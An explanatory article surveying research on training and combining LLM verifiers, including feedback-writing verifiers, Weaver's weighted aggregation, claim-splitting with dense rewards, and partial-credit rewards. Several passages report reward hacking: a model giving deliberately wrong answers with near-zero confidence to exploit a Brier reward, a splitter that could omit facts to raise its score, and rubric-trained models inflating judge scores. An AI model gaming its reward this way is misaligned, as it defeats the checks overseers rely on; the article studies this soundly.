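A verdict of "wrong" prompts a generator to try again without showing what to change. In *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement*, Wu and Raghunathan (2026) trained verifiers to give written feedback as well. The generator writes a solution, the verifier accepts or rejects it and explains why, and the generator revises. This continues until the verifier accepts a solution or 20 rounds have passed.

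Paying people to comment on thousands of solutions for training would be expensive, so Wu and Raghunathan used a teacher model that sees a correct solution, which makes mistakes easier to find. The teacher is the same model as the student, Qwen3-8B, with the reference solution added to its prompt. The student sees only the problem and the attempted solution. Distillation therefore passes on the benefit of having seen the reference, with no larger model involved.

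The training objective has two parts:

L = L_distillation + λ · L_verdict.

The first part is on-policy distillation, which provides a dense signal. The student writes feedback on a solution, and training moves its probabilities for each next token towards the teacher's. The second part is reinforcement learning with a sparse reward for a right verdict. The number λ sets the balance between them. After training, the verifier no longer needs the reference.

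Both parts seem to matter. Training on the verdict reward alone helped only slightly. SFT on feedback written by the same teacher gave no gain, which Wu and Raghunathan attribute to the lack of on-policy training. They do not claim that SFT would fail in general, and ThinknCheck did learn from fixed rationales, though these were short and its task did not require finding a flaw in a long argument.

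### The comparison with a larger generator

Wu and Raghunathan tested the system on competition problems that Qwen3-8B rarely or never solved in 32 attempts. They removed test problems that closely resembled training problems, which left about 150 in each of two groups. On the "Hard" group, which Qwen3-8B had solved in fewer than 20% of attempts, Qwen3-8B with the trained verifier scored 27.4% after up to 20 rounds, while Qwen3-32B without verification scored 17.8%. On the "Hardest" group, which Qwen3-8B had never solved, Qwen3-8B with the verifier scored 5.5% and Qwen3-32B scored 2.7%.

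The smaller model used much more computation for each problem. A loop that runs for all 20 rounds produces 21 solutions and 20 pieces of feedback, while the larger model wrote one solution. A 32-billion-parameter model needs roughly four times as much computation per token as an 8-billion-parameter one, so if the solutions were equally long, the 21 solutions alone would take about five times as much computation as the larger model's one. The feedback adds to that total, though loops that end early need less computation.

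Some of the advantage comes from this computation rather than from the training. With an untrained Qwen3-8B as verifier, the same loop reached 20.6% on the Hard group, already above the larger model's score. Training the verifier added another 6.8 points. Wu and Raghunathan did not give Qwen3-32B a similar number of retries and checks, so their result does not show that the smaller system is better when both use the same amount of computation.

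Given the same number of attempts, Qwen3-8B did better by revising one solution with feedback than by writing fresh solutions and keeping one that the verifier accepted. The opposite was true of a version trained with reinforcement learning on its first attempts only, probably because it had never learned to use feedback. The trained verifier improved both methods for every generator tested.

The verifier can also be smaller than the generator. With the 8-billion-parameter generator on the Hard group, a trained 4-billion-parameter verifier reached 26.4%, nearly matching the 8-billion-parameter verifier, and a trained 1.7-billion-parameter verifier reached 21.7%.

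The recipe also raised Qwen3-8B's score on a science benchmark, from 1.5% to 21.0% on problems the model had never solved. Qwen3-235B, which is about 30 times the size, scored 8.0% without verification. Wu and Raghunathan repeated the whole recipe for science, so the result shows that the method works in a second field but does not show that a verifier trained on mathematics transfers to it.

### Right verdicts with wrong explanations

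To measure the value of the verifier's explanations separately from that of its verdicts, Wu and Raghunathan replaced every verdict with the true one and varied only the explanation. On the Hard group, the untrained verifier's explanations raised accuracy by 5.2 points over a bare statement that the solution seemed wrong, and the trained verifier's explanations added another 3.2 points. The training therefore improved the explanations as well as the verdicts.

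The trained verifier still makes mistakes in calculation. One problem concerns a watch that loses 2.5 minutes a day and is set correctly at 1 p.m. on March 15. The question is how many minutes to add when it shows 9 a.m. on March 21. By the watch, 140 hours have passed. The solution applies the daily loss to those 140 hours and gets about 14.58 minutes. But the watch runs slow, so slightly more than 140 hours have really passed, and the exact correction is 336/23 minutes, or about 14.61.

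The trained verifier correctly rejected the solution, but its feedback marked the figure of 140 hours as wrong, then recalculated the elapsed time and got 140 hours again. It then wrote that the correction should depend on the actual elapsed time, which is close to the real mistake, but added that the time should be in days rather than hours, which makes no difference. The small model had learned to flag a plausible solution as suspect and to look in roughly the right place, but not to do the calculation that would have located the error, and Wu and Raghunathan did not give it a tool for that.

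## Combining many weak checkers and distilling them into one small model

If several verifiers make different mistakes, combining their judgments can cancel some of the mistakes and give a student model a better training target than a single teacher would. Weaver, which Saad-Falcon and colleagues released in June 2025, combines up to 33 open verifiers and distils their combined score into a model of about 400 million parameters.

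In the main experiments, Llama 3.3 70B writes 100 answers to each question and every verifier scores every answer. Some verifiers are reward models, which return a number rating the response, and others are general chat models that answer "correct" or "incorrect". Most of the verifiers have between 7 and 72 billion parameters. The system returns the answer with the highest combined score.

### Why a plain average falls short

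The simplest way to combine verifiers is to average their scores, but this gives an unreliable verifier as much influence as a reliable one. When each verifier chose answers on its own, the success rates of the best and the worst differed by up to 37.5 percentage points. The same score can also mean different things from different verifiers, since one reward model may give 0.8 to almost every answer and another only to the few it ranks highest.

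Weighting the verifiers by reliability can therefore help. With the correct label for every answer, Saad-Falcon and colleagues found weights that beat the plain average by up to 11.2 points. But verifiers are needed only when some of those labels are missing. When the researchers fitted the weights to labels for 1% of the data, accuracy dropped by about 20% on average.

### Estimating reliability from agreement

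Weaver compensates for the shortage of labels by measuring how often the verifiers agree with one another. The idea comes from weak supervision, a family of methods for combining unreliable labels.

A simplified case shows how it works. Suppose that half of all answers are correct, that each verifier is equally reliable on correct and wrong answers, and that the verifiers make their mistakes independently. Two verifiers that are right with probabilities a_i and a_j agree when both are right or both are wrong:

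P(agree) = a_i·a_j + (1 − a_i)(1 − a_j).

This rearranges to

2·P(agree) − 1 = (2a_i − 1)(2a_j − 1).

Suppose verifier A agrees with each of B and C 58% of the time, while B and C agree with each other 52% of the time. The left-hand sides are then 0.16, 0.16 and 0.04. Multiplying the first two and dividing by the third gives (2a_A − 1)² = 0.64, so A is right 90% of the time, and B and C are each right 60% of the time. This calculation needs no hand-marked answers. The equations have a second solution, in which A is right 10% of the time and B and C 40%, so the method has to assume that most verifiers are better than chance.

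Weaver estimates each verifier's true-positive rate (the share of correct answers the verifier accepts) and true-negative rate (the share of wrong answers it rejects). It searches for the rates that best reproduce the observed pattern of agreement among the verifiers. It uses labels for about 1% of the questions to estimate the overall share of correct answers and to set the cut-offs that turn scores into yes-or-no votes. Weaver also discards verifiers that give nearly every answer the same vote, which raised average accuracy from 79.4% to 85.2% in one comparison.

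Bayes' rule then combines the votes:

P(correct | votes) ∝ P(correct) × P(vote_1 | correct) × … × P(vote_m | correct).

Suppose A accepts an answer while B and C reject it. Half of all answers are correct, so the odds that this one is correct start at 1. Under Bayes' rule, A's acceptance multiplies the odds by 0.9/0.1 = 9, and each rejection multiplies them by 0.4/0.6 = 2/3. The final odds are 4 to 1, or an 80% chance that the answer is correct. A second answer that B and C accept but A rejects has a 20% chance of being correct. Weaver therefore chooses the first answer, whereas a majority vote would choose the second.

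The multiplication is only valid if the verifiers make their mistakes independently. If A accepts an answer and six verifiers like B reject it, the formula gives the answer a 44% chance of being correct. But if those six always make the same mistakes, they provide only as much evidence as one, and the chance is really 86%. *FUSE* (Lee, Ma et al., 2026) examined Weaver's data and found that the verifiers' scores were correlated even within the set of correct answers and within the set of wrong ones. The correlations were especially large among the reward models.

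### How much the weights add

Saad-Falcon and colleagues report an average accuracy of 87.7% on four benchmarks: MATH500 (competition problems), GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions), and MMLU College and MMLU Pro (exam questions). A majority vote among the same answers averaged 72.2%, and a perfect verifier would have reached 91.9%. OpenAI's o3-mini, a reasoning model, averaged 86.7% with one answer per question.

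Weaver's lead over o3-mini is doubtful. When Lee and colleagues ran its published code, Weaver scored 64.1% on GPQA Diamond instead of the reported 72.1%. They attribute such differences to typos in the original tables. The lower score reduces Weaver's average to 85.7%.

Much of the improvement over a majority vote comes from using many verifiers, regardless of how they are weighted. In the same rerun, a plain average of the verifiers' scores reached 92.4% on MATH500, compared with 93.4% for Weaver. The weights mattered more on GPQA Diamond, where the plain average reached 57.6%.

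Weights learned on one task can also fail on others. Lee and colleagues pooled 100 questions from each of five benchmarks and gave Weaver labels from only one of them. Weaver scored 79.6%, below the plain average's 80.8%. With an 8-billion-parameter generator, Weaver scored 58.4% and the plain average 64.2%. Labels from all five benchmarks did not lift Weaver above the plain average either, probably because a verifier's reliability varies from task to task and a single set of weights can't adjust for that.

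Zhang, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Aggregating LLM-Based Weak Verifiers for Spatial Layout Generation*, applied Weaver's weighting to room plans and poster designs. Their weak verifiers were short programs that a language model wrote to check each layout against its description. With about ten labelled layouts per task, the weighting generally beat a majority vote once they added a stricter filter that tested each program on those layouts, but it failed with Weaver's own filter alone.

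### The distilled student

Running 33 verifiers on 100 answers takes a lot of compute, so Saad-Falcon and colleagues trained ModernBERT-Large, a model with 396 million parameters, to predict the combined score. The model takes a question and an answer together and outputs one number, without a rationale. It was trained to match the probability that Weaver assigned to each answer, so this is distillation from graded scores.

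The student keeps 98.2% of Weaver's accuracy according to the paper's main text, and 98.7% according to its summary. The total computation for a question with 100 answers falls from 35.35 to 1.01 exaFLOPs (an exaFLOP is 10^18 arithmetic operations), a reduction of about 97%. The paper's headline reduction of 99.97% appears to cover only verification, since generating the answers accounts for nearly all of the remaining 1.01 exaFLOPs. The student runs on one graphics processor, while each 70-billion-parameter verifier ran on a machine with eight.

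The table shows the percentage of questions for which each method chose a correct answer. The student columns differ in the share of the benchmark used for training.

| Benchmark | First answer | Student, 5% | Student, 20% | Student, 80% | Full Weaver |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 78.0 | 78.4 | 83.9 | 91.4 | 93.4 |
| GPQA Diamond | 42.9 | 42.6 | 52.7 | 71.8 | 73.2 |
| MMLU College | 82.6 | 83.5 | 87.6 | 93.1 | 94.9 |
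| MMLU Pro | 69.9 | 69.2 | 76.8 | 87.8 | 90.2 |

Keeping 98% of the accuracy is easier than it sounds, because taking the first answer already gives 78% accuracy on MATH500. A stricter measure is how much of Weaver's improvement over the first answer the student keeps. With 80% of the data, the student keeps 85% to 88% of it on three benchmarks and 95% on GPQA Diamond. The GPQA Diamond result should be treated with caution because the student's 71.8% is higher than the full system's score in the rerun.

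Saad-Falcon and colleagues also distilled the plain average into the same small model. With 80% of the data, this student scored 89.1% on MATH500, 62.8% on GPQA Diamond and 84.7% on MMLU Pro, all below the student that learned from Weaver. It was slightly ahead on MMLU College, at 93.5%, where the plain average was also a slightly better teacher than Weaver. A better combined score therefore seems to produce a better student.

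### New tasks and new generators

Saad-Falcon and colleagues trained and tested the student on parts of the same benchmark. They describe such students as generalizable but report no test on a benchmark or generator absent from the student's training.

When trained on only 5% of the benchmark's data, the student scored within about a point of taking the first answer. This suggests that it needs a lot of data from the task it will check. It doesn't prove that the skill can't transfer, because 5% of MATH500 is only 25 questions' worth of answers, and a student trained on many subjects might do better. The paper also doesn't say whether the 80:20 split separated questions or only answers. If answers to one question fell on both sides, the student could have learned which final answer Weaver preferred for that question, and its score would be a poor measure of how well it checks answers to new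 questions.

The results support a narrower use, in which an organisation with a steady supply of similar questions and a fixed generator could run all 33 verifiers on a sample, train a student on the scores, and use only the student from then on. The saving would start only after the sample had been scored. If the generator changed, the student would need to be tested again and perhaps replaced, because the answers would contain different mistakes. Lee and colleagues point out that any fixed distilled model is vulnerable to a change in the material it checks.

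### When a stronger verifier helps

*Variation in Verification* (September 2025) shows in more detail when size matters for verifiers with no special training. Zhou and colleagues used 14 open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, plus GPT-4o, as both generators and verifiers. Each model answered 2,347 problems in mathematics, 1,196 on academic knowledge and 901 in logical and scientific reasoning, 64 times each.

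In the results described earlier, harder problems mainly lowered the true-positive rate, and stronger generators mainly lowered the true-negative rate. Two models that reasoned at length before giving a verdict were a partial exception, because they also rejected more of the wrong answers as problems got easier.

How a verifier's own problem-solving ability affects its balanced accuracy depends on the difficulty of the problems. On medium-difficulty problems, balanced accuracy rises almost linearly with the number of problems the verifier can solve. On hard problems it levels off or never rises, and on multiple-choice questions it can fall below chance. For example, with three options, a verifier that always picks a wrong option and accepts only answers that match its own will reject every correct answer and accept about half of the wrong ones, which gives a balanced accuracy of 25%.

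A model that can solve a problem may still miss a subtle mistake in someone else's solution. Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-32B both solve nearly all of the easiest mathematics problems, but their balanced accuracy as verifiers on those problems differs by about 10 points.

These models differ in training as well as size, unlike the code verifiers in a later section, which received the same training at three sizes. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) compared 37 models and found that larger verifiers rejected fewer correct answers but did not consistently accept fewer wrong ones. Verifiers helped most when the generator came from a different model family and least when they checked their own answers, which is a reason to include several families in a system such as Weaver.

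### Good enough, or equally poor

Zhou and colleagues compared GPT-4o with Qwen2.5-7B by their verification gain, which is the accuracy of the answers a verifier accepts minus the accuracy of all the answers. For a generator that is right with probability p, and a verifier with true-positive rate TPR and true-negative rate TNR, the gain is roughly

p·TPR / (p·TPR + (1 − p)(1 − TNR)) − p.

The difference between the two verifiers shrank on very easy problems, on very hard problems and with strong generators, which the formula helps to explain.

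When problems are so easy that the generator is right 95% of the time, even a perfect verifier can add only 5 percentage points, and a small verifier already accepts most of the correct answers. On very hard problems, both small and large verifiers often compare the answer with a wrong solution of their own. A verifier of any size has zero gain if it accepts correct and wrong answers equally often.

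With strong generators, the small and large verifiers both accept most wrong answers. Suppose a generator is right 70% of the time and both verifiers accept 95% of its correct answers. If the small verifier rejects 50% of the wrong answers and the large one 75%, their gains are about 12 and 20 points. If more convincing mistakes reduce those rates to 20% and 30%, the gains fall to about 3 and 6 points. On the reasoning tasks, GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-7B each rejected fewer than half of the strongest generator's wrong answers, and GPT-4o rejected fewer than Qwen2.5-7B.

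The small model is good enough only in the easy case, and only for choosing answers. Even when the difference in gain is small, verifiers may still differ in how many of the few remaining errors they catch. On very hard problems and with strong generators, the small model matches the large one because both fail, so using it saves money but leaves most of the errors in place.

Combining verifiers does not necessarily help. Lee and colleagues had Gemini 3 Pro write 50 answers to each of 649 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult test of expert knowledge, then used seven verifiers to choose one answer per question. A random choice was right 52.1% of the time. GPT-5.2, the best single verifier, reached 53.5%, and Weaver's weighted combination reached 51.2%. Their own method, which estimates the verifiers' reliability separately for each question, reached 54.3%.

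Verification helps more with weak and medium generators, whose mistakes are easier to spot. On fairly easy mathematics problems, checking by GPT-4o narrowed Gemma2-9B's gap behind Gemma2-27B from 10.3 points to 2.5.

Zhou and colleagues suggest choosing between a small and a large verifier by measuring the balanced accuracy of both on a labelled sample and taking the small one if the scores are close. The scores can also be close because both are near 50%, so the user has to check how high they are too.

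## A reward that gives partial credit in claim checking

A verifier may also do better if another model prepares the text it reads. A single sentence in a chatbot's biography of an actor may give a birth date, a birthplace and the names of both parents, and a verifier that judges the sentence as a whole can overlook one wrong name. Many fact-checking systems therefore split each sentence into subclaims, search for evidence on each one and have the verifier judge each subclaim against the evidence found for it. The sentence passes only if every subclaim passes.

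In *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification*, Magomere, Kochkina and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B to split claims into parts. The verifier, Bespoke Labs' 7-billion-parameter MiniCheck, has fixed weights, so Llama learns only to work out what needs to be checked.

### How a split changes the verdict

One test sentence correctly says that Harrison Ford was born on July 13, 1942, in Chicago, to the former radio actress Dorothy and the advertising executive John William "Christopher" Ford. An older splitting method, FActScore, produced fragments such as "1942 is a year" and repeated the year of birth many times. Another, VeriScore, produced the false subclaim that Ford's father was a former radio actress named Dorothy. The verifier rejected the true sentence when given either set of subclaims. The trained splitter produced four accurate subclaims, and the verifier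 accepted them.

Splitting too little also causes errors. The trained splitter did not split the claim that Howard Taylor attended the Royal College of Surgeons and received three high honors there. According to the evidence, he was a Fellow of the college and had received three high honors. The verifier accepted the claim, although the evidence did not show that he had attended.

In the *MiniCheck* experiments, splitting claims brought no consistent gain and took two to four times as much computation. The verifier there always had the right document, whereas here each subclaim is also a search query, so the split affects which evidence the verifier receives. Magomere and colleagues compare ways of splitting but do not report how the verifier performs on unsplit sentences.

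### The warm start

Training began with distillation from Llama 3.1 405B, a model about 50 times the size of the student. The teacher followed four steps. It picked out the part of a sentence that can be checked, replaced pronouns and other unclear references with names, noted relations such as cause or sequence, and then wrote the subclaims. For example, one sentence says that "Lina" mostly stayed out of public view after her son was born, married in 1970 and is otherwise little known. The procedure turns this into two subclaims that both name Lina Medina, and drops the remark that little else is known about her.

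The teacher split 15,700 sentences from chatbot responses. After discarding malformed outputs, Magomere and colleagues trained the student on 13,700 of the results in one pass of SFT. They did not test whether the teacher's splits led the verifier to correct verdicts, so the student learned the teacher's style of splitting at this stage, whether or not it suited the verifier.

GRPO then adapted the student to the verifier. The training data were 2,300 labelled claims from biographies written by ChatGPT and PerplexityAI, with Wikipedia as the source of evidence. The student split each claim eight times, and each split received the reward

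R = r_format + r_verifier + r_checklist,

where each term lies between 0 and 1.

The format term gives partial credit for output that a program can read. The model earns 0.4 for marking off the reasoning and the list of subclaims, 0.4 for a readable list, 0.1 for correct order and 0.1 for non-empty entries.

For the checklist term, Llama 3.3 70B answers five questions about each subclaim. A subclaim scores zero unless it is a complete sentence making one verifiable statement. Otherwise, its score is the sum of 0.40 if a reader could find the right evidence from it alone, 0.30 if it names everything explicitly, 0.15 if it keeps necessary qualifiers such as dates, and 0.15 if it adds nothing new. "He was born in July 1942" would probably score only 0.30, because it doesn't say who "he" is and so fails the first two of these criteria. The checklist term is the geometric mean of the subclaim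 scores (the nth root of the product of n scores), so a single zero makes the whole term zero.

### The sparse and dense verifier rewards

The verifier gives each subclaim a probability of being supported. In the sparse version of the verifier reward, the verdict is to accept the text if every probability reaches a cut-off and reject it otherwise. The reward is 1 if the verdict matches the label and 0 if not.

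The dense version is based on the Brier score, a squared-error measure from forecasting. It combines the probabilities into their geometric mean p and pays

r_verifier = 1 − (p − label)²,

where the label is 1 for a true text and 0 for a false one. Suppose the verifier gives two subclaims 0.9 and 0.6. Then p = √(0.9 × 0.6) = 0.735. If the text is true, the reward is 1 − (0.735 − 1)² = 0.93. If it is false, the reward is 1 − 0.735² = 0.46. With a cut-off of 0.5, the sparse reward would be 1 or 0.

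If another split of the same true text gives 0.9 and 0.9, the dense reward rises from 0.93 to 0.99, while the sparse reward is 1 for both splits.

The reward must use the label. Lu, Ziems and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification*, had already trained a splitting policy, DyDecomp, with a dense reward that needs no labels. That reward increased whenever the verifier became more confident, whether its verdict was right or wrong. On text from ChatGPT, confidence rose substantially but accuracy hardly changed.

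Magomere and colleagues took the Brier reward from Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, who had used it to train models that answer a question and state their confidence q. If the answer is right with probability c, the expected Brier reward is

1 − c(1 − q)² − (1 − c)q²,

which is highest when q = c, so the model does best by reporting its confidence honestly. On its own, this reward has a loophole, which Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) analyse in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*. A model can give a deliberately wrong answer with almost no confidence and collect nearly the full reward. Damani and colleagues closed the loophole by adding a separate reward for correct answers.

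A splitter can't use that trick, because it does not choose whether the text is true, but it can leave facts out. For the true text with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6, dropping the second subclaim raises the reward from 0.93 to 0.99. The checklist would not penalise this, since it scores each subclaim separately and has no item for missing facts. Three of the authors compared splits of 25 responses without knowing which method had produced each one, and found the trained model about as complete as the older methods. If the model learned to omit facts, the effect was probably small.

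### When the average hides a false claim

Suppose a text contains three claims and the verifier scores them 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2. A rule that requires every claim to hold rejects the text because of the third. The geometric mean of the scores is about 0.55, which slightly favors acceptance. The table compares this case with others.

| Verifier's probabilities | Geometric mean | Verdict if all must hold | Dense reward if the text is true | Dense reward if the text is false |
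|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.6 | 0.73 | accept | 0.93 | 0.46 |
| 0.9, 0.9 | 0.90 | accept | 0.99 | 0.19 |
| 0.9, 0.9, 0.2 | 0.55 | reject | 0.79 | 0.70 |
| 0.2 | 0.20 | reject | 0.36 | 0.96 |

In the third row, the splitter earns 0.70 on a false text, where its split exposed the false statement and led to the right verdict, but 0.79 on a true text, where the verdict is wrong.

The reward for correctly exposing a false text falls as the number of true subclaims in it grows. With nine subclaims at 0.9 and one at 0.2, the geometric mean is 0.77 and the reward is 0.40. If the splitter had left the text whole and the verifier had given it 0.2, the reward would have been 0.96. For false texts, the dense reward is therefore higher with fewer subclaims whenever the verifier can find the error without the split.

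One alternative is to use the lowest probability instead of the mean. *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (Oukelmoun, Semmar and De Chalendar, 2026) describes another, in which the detector also takes a geometric mean but sets the score to zero if the source contradicts any claim at least as strongly as it supports that claim. As a training reward, this would be somewhat sparse again, because every split that contains a contradicted claim would score zero.

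Averaging may suit some human labels better than the strict rule does. In *Averaging Bias*, Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026) had five language models judge summaries sentence by sentence. On two of four benchmarks, the average of these judgments tracked people's labels for whole summaries better than the strict rule did, for all five models. But the strict rule is appropriate here because the claims used to train the splitter came from DyDecomp's dataset, which merges single facts into claims and counts a claim as true only if all its parts are true.

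### Better on familiar text, worse on new text

Magomere and colleagues used two datasets to compare different combinations of training. One consists of 300 sentences from PerplexityAI's biographies, the same kind of text as in the reinforcement learning. The other, FELM, has 184 ChatGPT responses to questions about world knowledge. The scores are macro-F1 in per cent, the average of the F1 scores for supported and unsupported texts. All the reinforcement learning also used the format reward.

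| Training | PerplexityAI, F1 | FELM, F1 | PerplexityAI, subclaims | FELM, subclaims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, instructions only | 67.46 | 68.57 | 2.00 | 5.05 |
| Sparse verifier reward | 70.86 | 58.94 | 1.95 | 3.78 |
| Dense verifier reward | 72.71 | 64.94 | 1.49 | 3.40 |
| Distillation only | 71.55 | 66.39 | 2.28 | 5.01 |
| Distillation, then dense reward | 71.70 | 66.10 | 2.03 | 4.43 |
| Distillation, then checklist | 69.90 | 67.50 | 2.28 | 4.97 |
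| Distillation, then dense reward and checklist | 73.15 | 67.23 | 2.36 | 5.22 |

Without distillation, the dense reward beat the sparse one by 1.85 points on PerplexityAI and 6 points on FELM, but both trained models scored below the untrained model on FELM. A dense reward can therefore improve training on one kind of text and still leave the model worse on another.

Magomere and colleagues attribute the loss to coarser splits, which suited the verifier on the training text but not elsewhere. The subclaim counts partly support this, and the way the dense reward is calculated gives one reason it would happen. But coarseness can't be the whole explanation, because the dense version split FELM responses into even fewer subclaims than the sparse version did and still scored higher. The distilled model also lost 2 points despite making about as many subclaims as the untrained one.

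FELM differs from the training data in more than its subject. Its labels apply to whole responses, and the evidence comes from Google instead of Wikipedia. The verdict rule is also different, and a response passes if the harmonic mean of its subclaims' probabilities exceeds 0.5. The harmonic mean is more sensitive to low values than the geometric mean, but a long response with an error can still pass. For example, one subclaim at 0.2 and 29 at 0.9 give a harmonic mean of 0.81.

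The FELM scores are doubtful. The full system's balanced accuracy there is 56.37%, and a verifier with that balanced accuracy can't have a macro-F1 above about 61%, however common each label is. The reported 67.23% must therefore be a different kind of average, or one of the two figures is wrong. The untrained model's balanced accuracy on FELM is almost the same as the full system's, at 56.28%, but that figure may be a copying error, because each of the three untrained models has exactly the same balanced accuracy on FELM as on another dataset. FELM also has only 184 responses, so the 3.6-point gap between the untrained model and the dense version amounts to about seven responses.

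*DecomposeRL* (Roy Dipta, Padia and Ferraro, 2026) found a similar pattern after training a 7-billion-parameter model to break a claim into questions, answer them from a document and give a verdict. The training used seven rewards, and the paper tested leaving out five of them, one at a time. Balanced accuracy fell by at most 0.7 points on familiar datasets but by 1.7 to 4.8 points on two that the paper classes as out-of-domain. On those two, the untrained model scored 68.5% when it reasoned before answering. The model trained with all seven rewards scored 69.8%, but all five reduced versions scored below the untrained model. One of the two datasets, LLM-AggreFact, also appears in the paper's list of training sources, so it may not have been entirely new to the model.

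The Brier score does not always harm transfer. Damani and colleagues trained a model on one question-answering dataset and tested it on six others. Adding the Brier term to the correctness reward raised accuracy from 53.9% to 56.2% and reduced the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy from 0.46 to 0.21. Unlike the splitter, which learned to write for one particular verifier, their model learned to judge its own answers.

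### What the checklist adds

The checklist rewards qualities that a good subclaim should have regardless of subject or verifier. It also counteracts coarse splitting, because a subclaim that makes several statements should score zero. Adding the checklist to the distilled model with the dense reward produced more subclaims on both datasets and raised the score by 1.45 points on PerplexityAI and 1.13 on FELM. With the checklist but without the verifier reward, the model scored lower on PerplexityAI than with distillation alone, so well-formed subclaims were not enough by themselves.

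After distillation, the dense reward without the checklist added only 0.15 points on PerplexityAI, compared with 5.25 when training started from the original model. Apparently, the model had already learned from the teacher's examples most of what the reward could teach it. Magomere and colleagues did not test the sparse reward after distillation, so it is unclear whether the full system needs the dense one.

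The checklist depends on a language model's judgment, which training can exploit. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes models trained on medical and science questions, with GPT-4o-mini scoring their answers against a list of criteria. The scores rose sharply, while ratings from a stronger reference panel rose much less and then levelled off. A stronger scorer reduced the problem but did not eliminate it. The splitter's checklist also let some faults through. One subclaim, that a musician worked with four named people, combines four statements. Running a 70-billion-parameter judge during training also takes extra compute, and the next section examines whether dense rewards are worth it.

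### The full system

The full system averages 71.75% macro-F1 over six test sets. The table compares it with other splitters, all of which used the same verifier except DyDecomp, which used its own, Llama 3 8B.

| Splitter | Macro-F1 | Subclaims per text |
|---|---|---|
| Trained Llama 3.1 8B | 71.75 | 8.14 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, instructions only | 71.30 | 8.20 |
| Llama 3.1 405B (the teacher), instructions only | 71.07 | 8.71 |
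| Llama 3.1 8B with VeriScore's instructions | 69.76 | 8.33 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, instructions only | 69.17 | 7.75 |
| VeriScore's own trained 7B model | 68.89 | 6.70 |
| DyDecomp with Llama 3 70B | 65.91 | 1.66 |
| Llama 3.1 8B with FActScore's instructions | 65.51 | 22.92 |

The trained model matches splitters about 9 and 50 times its size. It also uses roughly a third as many subclaims as FActScore, so it requires fewer searches and calls to the verifier.

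The average gain of 2.58 points over the untrained model comes entirely from the four test sets of ChatGPT and PerplexityAI biographies, where the score rose by 2.0 to 7.5 points. The score fell by 1.3 points on FELM and by 0.8 on BingChat, a set of long responses from Microsoft's Copilot. The trained system's balanced accuracy on BingChat was 55.5%, not far above chance.

Magomere and colleagues also paired the trained splitter with ClearCheck-8B, a verifier it had not trained with. On the four sets of biographies, macro-F1 was 0.5 to 14.5 points higher than with the untrained splitter, so part of the skill carried over. The gain on FELM was under a point, and on BingChat the score fell from 24.9% to 18.7%. BingChat responses have about 30 subclaims each, and ClearCheck tended to reject too much.

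A good split is not enough if the verifier lacks the knowledge to judge the resulting claims. In one false sentence, the footballer Mauro Icardi was on loan from the Paris Saint-Germain club "and the Argentina national team". The splitter correctly isolated the claim about the national team. National teams do not loan out players, but the verifier accepted the claim.

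## Controlled tests of whether dense rewards are worth their cost

The experiments in this section train small models to solve problems or search for answers, not to check the work of others. They are still relevant to verifiers, because many verifiers learn through the same algorithm, GRPO, and the people training them face the same choice between a sparse reward that takes little compute and a finer one that may take more. The difference can be large. The claim splitter's Brier reward took almost no extra compute, since it only scored probabilities that the verifier had already produced, while its checklist needed a 70-billion-parameter model to judge every subclaim.

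A verifier can often guess the right verdict, so a correct verdict is weaker evidence of sound reasoning than a correct answer to a hard problem. This difference limits how far results from problem solving apply to verifiers.

### Partial credit from a reference answer

The dense rewards that need the fewest resources give partial credit for how closely an output matches a known answer. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents*, Jayadas, Plaat and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-0.8B to search Wikipedia for answers to questions that required linking two to four facts. The exact-match reward was 1 if the model's answer had the same words as the reference and 0 otherwise. The word-overlap reward was the F1 score between the words in the answer and those in the reference. If the reference is "Saint Petersburg" and the model answers "Saint Petersburg, Russia",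 exact match gives 0 and word overlap gives 0.8. A third reward also used word overlap but gave 0.1 for a completely wrong answer in the right format.

Jayadas and colleagues trained with each reward using three random seeds and tested the models on 51,713 questions from seven datasets, six of which were not used in training. Before training, the model matched the reference exactly on 9.2% of questions, averaged over the datasets. Within 180 training steps, the average reached 27.1% with the exact-match reward, 30.5% with word overlap and 30.7% with the third reward. The exact-match reward came last with every seed, even though the test also measured exact matches.

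The likely reason is that exact-match scoring often gives every output in a group the same score. Early in training, fewer than 5% of answers matched exactly. With five outputs per question, at least 78% of groups would then contain no exact match and give no training signal. Word overlap can still distinguish a near miss from a complete failure. Jayadas and colleagues offer this as a hypothesis because they did not record the spread of rewards within groups. They add that larger groups might solve the problem without a denser reward.

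The dense rewards mainly taught the model to finish. On the test questions that need several facts, the models trained on exact match gave no usable answer in 22.8% of attempts, compared with 12.7% for those trained on word overlap and 5.0% for those trained on the third reward. When the exact-match models did finish after two searches, they were right slightly more often than the others.

Word overlap's advantage over exact match may not last with longer training or hold for larger models. In the one exact-match run that continued to 310 steps, the score rose from 24.9% to 31.8%, although word overlap reached 35.2% with the same seed. Jayadas and colleagues also chose each run's best checkpoint on the test questions, which inflates all the scores, perhaps unequally. They cite an earlier study of models with at least 3 billion parameters in which word overlap did worse than exact match because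 the models stopped giving answers.

A yes-or-no verdict can't be partly right in this way. Partial credit would suit a verifier that has to name the faulty line or list several flaws. Partial credit is also less necessary at first for a verifier that only gives verdicts, since only about 6% of groups of five random guesses would all get the same score.

A worked solution allows an even finer comparison. In *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026) trained a half-billion-parameter model on school mathematics and rewarded it for the share of its steps that matched the reference calculation. This model solved 63.7% of the test problems, compared with 53.8% for one rewarded only for its final answer. The step-based reward required no extra sampling because the dataset already included worked solutions.

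The reasoning itself did not improve. In a sample of 45 problems, 22% of the step-rewarded model's solutions were logically sound, compared with 40% of the other model's. Only 64% of its steps matched the reference, compared with 77%, although it had been trained to match them. Its solutions were also long and repetitive. Palandye and colleagues report no repeat runs, so the size of the gain is uncertain. A verifier trained this way might likewise give more correct verdicts without better rationales, which would matter to anyone who relies on them.

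### Dense rewards at equal budgets

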